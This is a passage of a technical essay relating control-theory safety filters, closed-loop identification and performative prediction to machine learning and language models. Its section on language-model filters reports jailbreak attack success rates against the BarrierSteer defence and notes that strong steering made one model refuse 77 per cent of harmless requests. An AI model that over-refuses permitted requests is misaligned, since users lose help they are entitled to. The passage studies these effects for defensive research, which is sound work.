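The robot's planner proposes a move of 5 metres, which would reduce the gap from 10 metres to 5. The rule requires each move to leave at least 80% of the current gap, in this case 8 metres, so the filter cuts the move to 2 metres. The next move can be at most 1.6 metres, and the one after that 1.28. After ten such steps the gap is still about 1.07 metres, and it never reaches zero.

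The original 5-metre move was safe, because this robot could have stopped afterwards. A filter based on the viability kernel would have allowed it. The barrier filter is stricter, but it slows the robot gradually instead of stopping it abruptly at the last moment.

For the braking car, the gap is not a valid barrier function, because at speed 6 and gap 10 the rule allows a move of 2 metres, but the car travels 4 even under full braking. Subtracting the stopping distance from the gap gives a valid one. In this example, h = 10 − 6 = 4, and full braking leaves h unchanged, so the car always has an action that satisfies the rule. Finding a valid barrier function is easy for a car and a wall but generally hard, for much the same reasons as finding a Lyapunov function.

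### Supervisors and backup controllers

In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded a theory of *supervisory control* for systems that change through separate events, such as the machines on a production line. They model the system, called the plant, as a finite diagram of states and events. A *supervisor* watches the events and can disable some of them, but not those classed as uncontrollable. It cannot force an event to happen. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) compares supervisors to parents in this respect.

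One example is a coffee machine that can grind and brew in any order, although only two recipes are acceptable: one grind followed by two brews, or two grinds followed by three brews. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button. After the first grind, the supervisor allows both grinding and brewing, since either recipe is still possible. After the second grind, it disables grinding.

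A supervisor that disabled everything would be safe, so the theory adds two requirements. The supervisor must be *non-blocking*, meaning the machine can always still finish a task. It must also be *maximally permissive*, disabling an event only when safety or non-blocking requires it. If any safe, non-blocking supervisor exists, exactly one is maximally permissive. Roughly, if two acceptable supervisors differ on whether to allow an event, a third can allow it, because the one that allows it already provides a safe way to continue.

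The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to whole controllers. A sophisticated controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. A switch hands control to the backup before the state leaves the region from which the backup can recover. The abort rule that Cassel and colleagues added to their learning algorithm for linear systems follows the same pattern. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what safe switching requires in practice, including enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for handing control back that prevent constant switching.

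### Shielding a learner

*Shielding* is the closest machine learning counterpart to supervisory control. It began in hardware design, where *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small corrective circuit to a design too complex to verify. For a traffic light controller, the shield would change the output if both roads were about to get a green light. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to programs that learn by trial and error.

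One example is a heated water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litres flow out per second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how much the heater uses at each water level.

To build the shield, an algorithm combines the safety rules with a rough model of the tank and treats the result as a game. The learner picks a valve position, and the environment picks the worst change in level that the model permits. This game had 602 states. The algorithm repeatedly removes states, much as for the car, until the learner can always avoid breaking a rule from any state that remains. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of maximum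 inflow could bring it to 100.

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Either way, standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees if the learner can see the shield's state, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning problem.

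Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Shielding also sped up learning in most of the tests, and the reported shields took two seconds or less to compute. But because a post-posed shield corrects unsafe actions, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

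### Whether supervisors contain shields

Preemptive shields are a special case of supervisors. In the translation, the learner's actions are controllable events, the environment's responses are uncontrollable ones, and the plant's diagram makes them alternate. A task counts as finished whenever the learner has acted and the environment is about to respond. Non-blocking then means only that the learner always has at least one action left. The maximally permissive supervisor for this plant allows exactly the actions that the shield allows.

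Supervisors can also guarantee that a task remains possible, which shields that enforce only safety rules do not. Suppose the coffee machine's only safety rule is that every delivered cup must follow a recipe. A third grind doesn't break this rule, and neither would grinding forever, so a shield would allow the third grind. A supervisor would disable it, because the machine could then never deliver a cup that follows a recipe.

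| | Supervisor | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Any order, and the environment may always act first | Learner and environment take turns |
| Requirements | Safety, and the ability to finish a task | Safety |
| Form of intervention | Disables events | Removes actions from a list, or replaces the chosen action |
| Least restrictive solution | Unique, if any solution exists | Also exists, for the preemptive kind |

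The contrast in the first row comes from *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025). The contrast doesn't affect the translation, because the diagram of a plant can impose turns. The last row explains why shields enforce only safety rules. Ehlers and colleagues consider a rule that a program must keep granting requests, with no deadline. Any finite controller grants the first request within some number of steps, and a controller that waits one step longer also obeys the rule, so no finite controller is the most permissive.

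The central computation in shields was already available in supervisory control, but shields add some useful features that the basic supervisory theory lacks. A post-posed shield chooses a replacement action, which a supervisor cannot do. The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues also limit how many consecutive steps the output may differ from the original design's output after a violation.

### What learned filters gain and lose

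All of these filters need a model of the system, and barrier filters also need the function h. Researchers have tried to learn both from data. In 2018 Gal Dalal and colleagues introduced the *safety layer*, which learns how an action will change a constrained quantity in the next step. It then changes the action as little as needed to keep the predicted value within its limit. The safety layer closely resembles a barrier filter, but because it predicts only one step ahead, the designer of a car's braking system would have to include the stopping distance in the limit.

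A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later on. The program rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Reinforcement learning can also estimate V from reachability analysis. Standard algorithms may not converge on the original formula, so researchers add a discount factor γ just below 1. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use the version

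Q(x,u) = (1 − γ)·m(x′) + γ·min{ m(x′), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′) },

where m is the distance to failure, such as the gap in the car example. Q tells the filter which actions to reject, and the action with the highest Q serves as the fallback.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) used a Lyapunov function to decide where a learner may explore. Suppose that, in a noise-free version of the reactor, the controller halves the temperature deviation x at each step, apart from an unknown effect d(x). The Lyapunov function x² then falls whenever |d(x)| is less than |x|/2. If the data so far show that |d(x)| is at most 0.1x², this holds for deviations below 5 degrees, so the learner may experiment within that range. If the new measurements halve the bound, the range grows to 10 degrees. The guarantee holds with high probability if d(x) is smooth enough that measurements at one temperature limit its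 value at nearby ones.

Learning extends filters to systems whose equations are unknown and to inputs such as camera images, for which a grid would be impractical, but it weakens the guarantee. A shield is certain to work if its model covers everything the environment can do, whereas a learned critic provides only an estimate. In the terms of Brunke and colleagues, the critic encourages the system to meet a constraint without guaranteeing that it will. Its errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set, where cautious data collection yields the fewest examples.

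### Mostly imports

Most of this work borrows from control theory and credits it. Berkenkamp and colleagues present their method as an extension of control-theoretic results on Lyapunov stability. Pandya and colleagues cite work on reachability and barrier functions, as well as several reviews of safety filters.

Shielding is less straightforward. Alshiekh and colleagues cite 24 works, none of them by Ramadge and Wonham or on Simplex or barrier functions. By the strict definition, the part of their result that supervisory control already covered is a rediscovery. But at least one of them, Rüdiger Ehlers, knew the older theory well. In 2016, a year before the shielding paper, he and his co-authors published the comparison of supervisory control with *reactive synthesis*, a branch of computer science that constructs programs from logical specifications.

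The shielding paper took its method from reactive synthesis and credited it. Reactive synthesis goes back to a problem that Alonzo Church posed in 1957. Ehlers and colleagues write that computer science and control engineering had considered such problems "largely separately", so the two fields had duplicated each other's work long before machine learning researchers adopted the computer science version for shielding.

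The missing reference may still have slowed others down. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to connect supervisory control theory and reinforcement learning. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) described its method as a special case of supervisory control in which the supervisor can disable every action. It proposed extending the method to uncontrollable actions, which supervisory control theory had addressed from the start.

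### Filters for language models

Safety filters are easiest to apply to a language model when it controls a machine, because the state is physical and the filter doesn't depend on whether a language model produced the command. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that adjust a model's commands before they reach the hardware.

Pandya and colleagues go further and build a filter whose input is text. They argue that ordinary guardrails, which detect a harmful output and refuse to produce it, fail when inaction is dangerous. A model steering a car towards an obstacle can't make the situation safe by declining to answer. Their filter, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion parameters. They trained it in simulators to estimate Q and suggest a safe alternative. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the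 words the model produces.

In a simulated driving task with text descriptions of the road, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way itself. A version with access to the car's true position did so in 85.2 per cent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5 per cent. The researchers also trained a conventional guardrail to stop the car when the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped because the guardrail predicted one step ahead and intervened when recovery was no longer possible, as in the example with the wall.

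ReGuard's monitor was too optimistic, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions from which the recovery policy later failed. In a shopping task with a 50-dollar budget, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training, but eight carts are too few to show much about how the two compare.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers the model produces for each word or word fragment it writes. The method trains a small network b to be positive on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. When a hidden state crosses the boundary, the filter moves it back towards the safe side with the smallest change that satisfies the barrier inequality.

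Across nine standard methods of provoking harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on the model Ministral-8B fell from 51 to 0.8 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded in about 20 per cent of attempts on Ministral-8B and 53 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, down from 74 and 70 per cent without the filter. Tran and colleagues report that the method preserves the models' usefulness, and the scores support this for most models. But the accuracy of the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. At the strongest steering setting, this model also refused 77 per cent of harmless requests, up from 29 per cent.

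The method's proof assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction at each step, so the model resembles the robot that can stop at once rather than the car with a braking distance. The proof therefore does not address whether a state that looks harmless already commits the model to a bad outcome. The guarantee also concerns hidden states, so it extends to unsafe text only if b captures what people mean by unsafe text.

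Another problem is that a barrier filter can let the state get arbitrarily close to the boundary. The robot's gap, for example, shrinks to about a centimetre after 30 steps. This leaves no room for error with text, where the boundary's position is an estimate. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, designed a filter that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary of a toxicity classifier. They proved that the margin holds under certain conditions on the model and the classifier, and tested the filter in simulations on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

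### Defining the state and the safe set for text

The obvious candidate for the state of a conversation is the complete text so far, which determines the probabilities of the model's next words but not who is asking or what they will do with the answer. In supervisory control terms, the user's next message is an uncontrollable event.

The safe set is even harder to define. The same paragraph about which household chemicals react dangerously could help one reader prevent an accident and another cause one, so the text alone cannot determine whether it is safe. Tran and colleagues draw the boundary of the safe set from labelled responses, giving every word of an unsafe response the same label, even in an innocuous opening sentence. Pandya and colleagues define safety by outcomes, which is closer to what people care about but requires a simulator that reliably predicts the consequences. They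 consider this an open challenge in many domains. Their filter also enforces one fixed definition of failure. For robots, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* proposes a learned filter that takes the constraint as a written instruction, so users can change it without retraining.

A standard way to handle an uncertain state in control theory is to allow an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the observations. Pandya and colleagues mention this option but simplify by assuming that each text history corresponds to a single real situation. Applied strictly to open conversation, the cautious rule would block much ordinary help, because most requests are consistent with at least one situation in which answering leads to harm.

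## Learning from data that the model's own decisions produced

A safety filter needs a model of the system it protects. Engineers often have to build that model from data recorded while a controller was running, because switching the controller off would be dangerous or expensive. They call this *closed-loop identification*. Machine learning researchers are in a similar position when a deployed model influences the data they later use to retrain it.

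### What a closed loop hides

Suppose a system follows y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise, and its operator always applies u = −0.6·y. The log then follows

y(t+1) = (a − 0.6·b)·y(t) + noise.

As with the reactor under a fixed gain, no amount of such data separates a from b. A system with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and one with a = 1.2, b = 1 both give a coefficient of 0.6.

Now the operator switches the feedback off to save energy. Over 20 steps, a deviation of one unit shrinks to 0.12 in the first system and grows to 38 in the second. The operator cannot tell from the log whether the system is safe without its controller, even if the log covers years of trouble-free running.

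In the 1970s, Torsten Söderström, Lennart Ljung and Ivar Gustavsson worked out the conditions under which closed-loop data identify a system. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which open-loop data determine the parameters uniquely but closed-loop data may not. What an engineer can learn from closed-loop data depends on the system, on what the engineer already knows about the controller, and on which inputs the engineer can vary.

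*Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that feedback can also bias the estimates, because it makes the input depend on past disturbances. A house's boiler works hardest on the coldest days, so someone who compared boiler output with room temperature and ignored the weather might conclude that heating does nothing.

### Getting the information back

The most direct remedy is to add a signal r that the engineer chooses, so that u = −0.6·y + r. The logged data then follow y(t+1) = (a − 0.6·b)·y + b·r + noise. The engineer can estimate b from the response to r, then use the coefficient on y to find a. A small signal requires more data, though. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and r has one of 0.1, the engineer needs about 10,000 steps to reduce the standard error of b to 0.1.

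*Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) confirms that a signal of this kind makes the standard single feedback loop identifiable. Engineers can add the signal to the controller's target or output, and the choice affects the properties of the resulting model, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). A stronger signal reduces the bias from feedback, as *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) shows for electrical loads.

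The engineer can also switch between controllers. Using a gain of 0.6 and then a gain of 0.8 gives two numbers, a − 0.6·b and a − 0.8·b, which are 0.6 and 0.5 for the first system but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. Each gain must keep the system under control while it is in use. A gain of 0.2 would give the second system a coefficient of exactly 1, so its deviations would never die out. Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, prove that a finite number of linear controllers is generically enough, even with infinitely many candidate systems. They also show that switching can be compatible with good control, which they call "perhaps surprising".

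Sometimes the controller is already complicated enough. If the operator reacts one step late, with u(t) = −0.6·y(t−1), the log follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − 0.6·b·y(t−1) + noise,

and the two coefficients give a and b separately. A curved rule such as u = −0.6·y − 0.1·y³ also works, because the coefficient of y³ is −0.1·b. Both tricks assume that the system is simpler than its controller. If the system had a delayed effect c·y(t−1) of its own, the late operator's log would reveal only c − 0.6·b.

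### Predictions that change outcomes

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning researchers call such predictions *performative*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a theory of what happens when a company trains a model, deploys it, collects new data and trains again.

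Economists had worried about this for much longer. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the prediction, the graph of outcome against prediction must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal, so at least one prediction comes true after publication.

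Their theorem shows that such a prediction exists, but not that retraining will reach it. In the simplest example, a model gives everyone the same prediction θ, and the average outcome is 1 + ε·θ, where ε measures how strongly people respond to the prediction. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average outcome, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + ε·θ.

With ε = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1.2 it moves to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing. A self-consistent prediction exists here too, at −5, but retraining moves away from it. In general the self-consistent value is θ* = 1/(1 − ε), and subtracting it from both sides gives

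θ(k+1) − θ* = ε·(θ(k) − θ*).

Retraining therefore converges from any starting point exactly when ε lies strictly between −1 and 1.

### Retraining as a loop with a gain

Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of this for models with many parameters. They call the population *ε-sensitive* if changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε·d. They measure the shift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The result also depends on β, a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss function changes when a data point moves, and γ, the least curvature of the loss.

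The proof has three steps:

1. Changing the deployed parameters by d shifts the data by at most ε·d.
2. That shift changes the gradient of the average loss by at most β·ε·d.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most β·ε·d/γ.

If ε·β/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two candidate models closer together, so retraining leads to the same *stable* model from any starting point. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1, as in the simple example. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can diverge if any one of the assumptions is dropped.

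In control theory, ε·β/γ is a *loop gain*. The population amplifies a change in the model by a factor of at most ε, and the training procedure amplifies a change in the data by a factor of at most β/γ. By George Zames's small-gain theorem of 1966, a feedback loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. The performative result is the same test applied to two memoryless components, one of which outputs a probability distribution. I would call this a close analogue rather than a rediscovery, because most of the work is in finding a measure of distance for which a population has a gain at all.

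The loop-gain view also helps to explain a later improvement. Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves, since drivers avoid a road that an app expects to be busy. Suppose ε = −1.2, so that plain retraining overshoots further each time. If the company instead trains on equal amounts of data from the last two deployments, the update becomes

θ(k+1) = 1 − 0.6·θ(k) − 0.6·θ(k−1),

which converges. The older data damp the oscillation, much as a filter would in a control loop. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that training on earlier deployments as well extends convergence to a broader class of problems. Averaging does not rescue the self-fulfilling case with ε = 1.2, where the predictions run away in one direction.

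Other researchers have kept the retraining loop but changed its steps. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops statistical inference for models that a company retrains this way. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) trains each new model against the worst distribution near the observed one, and again proves convergence by showing that the update is a contraction.

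### Accurate predictions and good outcomes

At a stable point, new data give the company no reason to change its model, even though the model may not be the best one available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The reactor that ran indefinitely on false estimates had the same problem.

The simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose ε is still 0.5, but higher predictions also make people's outcomes more varied, with variance θ². The stable prediction is still 2, and its expected squared error is 4. A prediction of 0.4 leads to an average outcome of 1.2, so it is too low by 0.8 on average, but its expected squared error is only 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8. The company does better with the biased prediction because lower predictions make people's outcomes less varied.

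Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Control engineers build controllers to steer a plant, usually toward a target that someone has agreed on. A bank or a video platform may steer its customers or users without having agreed on a target with them.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two medical examples that show why accuracy is a poor measure of success when predictions affect outcomes. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct. A prediction that a patient will be readmitted to hospital may lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so a useful prediction looks like a mistake.

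### The same remedies under other names

To predict what a new model would do, a company has to separate the effect of people's circumstances from the effect of its own predictions. Suppose an applicant's outcome is y = α·x + β·ŷ, where x is a measure of debt and ŷ is the bank's prediction. If the bank has always used ŷ = ξ·x, it can estimate only the sum α + β·ξ from its records, not α and β separately. Replacing α, β and ξ with a, b and −0.6 gives a − 0.6b, the coefficient from the reactor-like system at the start of this section.

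Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that without further assumptions, data collected under any deterministic prediction rule cannot identify the effect of the predictions. They also give three conditions under which such data can identify it.

The first is randomised predictions. If the bank uses ŷ = ξ·x + η, with η random, the response to η reveals β. Here η serves as the control engineer's added signal. Some companies already add noise to published predictions to protect privacy. Banks have less freedom to do so, because regulation prevents them from assigning interest rates at random. For each applicant, the old model must also have had some chance of making the prediction that the new one will make.

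The second condition is an *overparameterised* model, which here means one more complex than the direct effect of x. If ŷ = γ·x² + ξ·x and the direct effect is linear, the coefficient of x² in the outcome is β·γ, so the analyst can find β. If debt also has a direct x² effect, the analyst again has more unknowns than equations. The curved controller works for the same reason and has the same weakness.

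Discrete predictions are a third way to identify how a prediction affects the outcome. Two applicants on either side of a threshold may be almost identical but receive different credit grades, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold reveals the effect of the grade. Economists call this *regression discontinuity*. Similarly, if an on-off heater applies u = 1 below the target and u = −1 above it, the next value of y jumps by 2·b at the target. The estimate holds only near the threshold unless the effects of x and ŷ are additive, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume in order to extend it to everyone.

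They did not include switching, the other classical remedy, but Hardt (2026) arrives at something very similar in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Each round of retraining deploys a different model. In the simple example with ε = 1.2, the first three models are 0, 1 and 2.2. The ratio of successive changes, (2.2 − 1)/(1 − 0), is exactly 1.2, so two updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, even though retraining diverges.

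| Closed-loop identification | Performative prediction | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Added external signal | Randomised predictions | Same idea |
| Sufficiently complex feedback | Overparameterised model | Same algebra in the linear case |
| On-off feedback | Discrete predictions | Close, but the prediction result also covers nonlinear direct effects |
| Switching between controllers | Comparing successive retrained models | Same idea, with two settings giving two equations |

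Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used census records of income from California and simulated the effect of predictions on them. When the old model was linear and deterministic, adding its recorded predictions as an input made forecasts for a new model worse than leaving them out. When the old model included random noise or squared terms, or its predictions were rounded, the same method did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment. The simulated effects were additive by design, so the experiments show that the method works with finite data, but not that real effects are additive.

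Their reference list contains one paper from a control journal and nothing on system identification. By the strict definition, the linear example is a rediscovery. The general theorem comes from the statistics of cause and effect, which they credit and where the same gap in the data is called a *lack of overlap*. As with shielding, they took the idea from a neighbouring field that had developed its own version. The control literature was not hard to find. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) cites articles with "closed-loop" in their titles from 1989 onwards.

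### Strong feedback

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers only weak feedback, but a platform's ranking may influence clicks more than the quality of a video does. Hardt adds a penalty δ·θ² to the squared error, which changes the update to

θ(k+1) = (1 + ε·θ(k))/(1 + δ).

This converges whenever |ε| < 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 3.33 instead of growing without limit. The average outcome is then 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5, so the predictions are stable but a third too low.

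Hardt argues that this often does not matter, because a platform may only need to rank videos correctly. If one video has twice the underlying quality of another, its prediction also settles at twice the other's. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the stable point of the original, unpenalised problem, but using it with ε = 1.2 would be a bad idea, because the two predictions would be −5 and −10, which puts the better video last.

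Hardt presents the penalty as a new use for regularisation, which machine learning researchers normally add to help a model generalise. Control engineers had already used the same kind of penalty, the leak in σ-modification, to keep a feedback loop bounded. The theorems differ because the leak acts inside a controller that adapts continuously, but the purpose is the same. Hardt cites no work from control or system identification.

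A platform can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the correct order for any strength of self-fulfilling feedback, unless the first model's predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to true quality. Suppose 90 per cent of a click depends on the ranking and 10 per cent on quality. The error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and true quality, then falls by at least 10 per cent per round, reaching about a tenth of its initial value or less after 22 rounds.

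The same calculation applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If each round's training data contain 10 per cent fresh human text and 90 per cent text from the latest model, the initial error shrinks by 10 per cent per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add to the pool in those proportions, the error falls much more slowly, taking roughly 1,500 rounds to halve when the starting pool is the size of one round's additions.

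These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model that learns only from its own output never changes. In practice, a rare word that is missing from one round's sample can disappear permanently, which is part of what researchers mean by *model collapse*. The two-update method for measuring feedback is also unreliable when the baseline changes between rounds. If ε = 0.5 but the baseline rises from 1 to 1.3, the models are 0, 1 and 1.8, and the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Hardt acknowledges this limit.

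### Populations are not plants

The mathematics carries over surprisingly well, but people, unlike a reactor, respond to what they believe about the model. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra care may exaggerate symptoms. Researchers call this *strategic classification*. Publishing the model's decision rule can therefore change the system.

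People also affect one another. Sending one driver down a side street has little effect on traffic there, but sending every driver jams the street. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that, in such cases, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from deploying a new model for everybody. A small randomised trial may therefore misestimate the effect of full deployment, even though it looks like the ideal external signal.

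Some groups can also drop out of the data. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak report that Pagan and colleagues used dynamical systems theory to classify such feedback loops, and distinguished open from closed loops. So at least part of this literature draws on neighbouring mathematics.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on a sample of people generalises to the whole population when both the sample and the population react to its predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the rest of the population does the opposite. They illustrate their bounds with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a hypothetical job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment.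 The more people the centre assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee that its model will work for the whole country.

This seems to contradict control theory, where a stronger signal makes a system easier to identify. But control engineers record the signal and estimate the response to it, while Rodemann and colleagues assume almost nothing about how people respond, so each additional person affected by the predictions adds to what could go wrong.

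### Text generators that read their own output

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text. During most of its training, it predicts each token only from text that people wrote, even where it would have written something else. This method is called *teacher forcing*. When the model is in use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Researchers call the resulting weakness *exposure bias*.

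A model with a single parameter shows how errors can build up. Suppose a quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per step, but the model predicts that it grows by 1 per cent. Each one-step prediction from real data is only about 2 per cent off. But if the model starts from a value of 1 and uses each prediction as its next input, it reaches 2.7 after 100 steps, while the true value is 0.37.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, connect this weakness to system identification. They describe teacher forcing as open-loop identification and text generation as closed-loop operation. A model that fits open-loop data well can perform very poorly under feedback, and they write that "exposure bias is this same result, restated for generative models".

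I think the comparison is useful, but "same result" is too strong. In the system with u = −0.6·y, a and b remain unknown even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Exposure bias disappears under those conditions. If a model has the right next-token probabilities after every text that could occur, their product is the right probability for every complete text, so the model's writing has the same distribution as the human original. The errors occur because the model is slightly wrong, not because anything is unidentifiable. The generation loop also contains no unknown plant, because the next state is the old text with the new token added.

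Amo Alonso and Pavone cite two papers from the 1990s for their claim, but not the identifiability work of the 1970s. The two papers concern imperfect models and how to fit them for use in control, so on that narrower reading the parallel holds. Control engineers also have a closer counterpart to teacher forcing, because they distinguish between fitting a model to make one-step predictions from measured data and fitting it while it runs on its own earlier outputs. They call the second approach *output error*, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* describes a family of such methods for closed loops.

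Machine learning researchers have tried similar fixes. *Free running* trains the model entirely on its own output, which makes the training signal very noisy at the start, when that output is nearly random. *Scheduled sampling* begins with real text and gradually mixes in the model's words. But the target is still the next word of the original text, which may no longer make sense after the model's words. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use in the last stage of training, avoids this problem by scoring whole outputs that the model wrote.

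Amo Alonso and Pavone note that free running and scheduled sampling lack the guarantees of closed-loop identification, and they consider extending those guarantees to text generators an entirely open problem. For example, nobody has yet shown what persistent excitation would mean for a conversation.

### Copying an expert

*Behaviour cloning* trains a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat it as the counterpart of teacher forcing, because the training data contain only situations that the expert reached. Suppose a cloned driver has a 0.1 per cent chance per step of making a mistake from which it never recovers. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course. Over 200 steps, the average rises to about 19, because the mistake is more likely to happen during a longer drive and more steps remain after it.

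Whether small errors compound like this depends on the stability of the loop that the learner creates, which control engineers know how to analyse when they have a model. Take a reactor whose temperature deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step when left alone, and an expert who halves it at each step instead. If the learner copies the expert but always adds 0.1 to the input, the deviation settles at 0.2. Now suppose the expert never let the deviation exceed 1, so the learner has no examples outside that range and does nothing there. A single shock that pushes the deviation past 1 is then enough for the temperature to run away.

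In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. In each round, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation that came up, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. Ross and colleagues linked the method to regret bounds from online learning and proved a guarantee for the learner's performance in the situations its own actions lead to. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore understate the method when they call it a heuristic attempt to collect data under the controller that will actually run.

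Closed-loop data solve the problem here, although they caused the trouble with a and b. The two systems with a coefficient of 0.6 differ only once someone changes the feedback, so closed-loop data are enough for an operator who intends to keep the same feedback. A learner that copies an expert imperfectly has already changed the feedback, so it needs data from its own loop. Collecting those data means letting an unfinished controller reach states that the expert would have avoided, which on a real machine again requires a trusted backup.

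## Accurate models that yield poor decisions

Engineers usually judge a model of a plant by how well it predicts. But a controller may depend on only a few features of the model, so a model that predicts better can give a worse controller. Around 1990, control engineers built a research programme called *identification for control* on this observation. Machine learning researchers named the same problem *objective mismatch* in 2020 and later applied the idea to language models.

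### Two models of one reactor

An operator runs the reactor with a = 1.2, b = 1 and noise of variance 1 under u = −0.7·x + r, where r is a small random signal with standard deviation 0.1, and then uses the log to compare two models. The objective doesn't penalize control effort, so the optimal gain under each model is â/b̂.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (â, b̂) | (0.675, 0.25) | (2.4, 2) |
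| Mean squared prediction error on the log | 1.006 | 1.347 |
| Recommended gain | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Real multiplier under that gain | −1.5 | 0 |

The noise alone contributes an error of 1, so model A predicts almost as well as any model could. But its controller makes deviations change sign and grow by half at every step, while model B's controller is the best possible.

As in closed-loop identification generally, a log recorded under a gain of 0.7 mainly provides information about a − 0.7·b. Model A gets this value right, and model B's value is 0.5 too high. But the best gain depends on a/b, and the log contains little information about that ratio. After 180 steps, the standard error of b̂ is still about 0.75, so an estimate of b as poor as model A's would not be unusual.

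If the operator had used a gain of 1.2 while recording, the errors would have been about 1.15 for model A and 1.01 for model B. The ranking of the models depends on which controller was running.

### Identification for control

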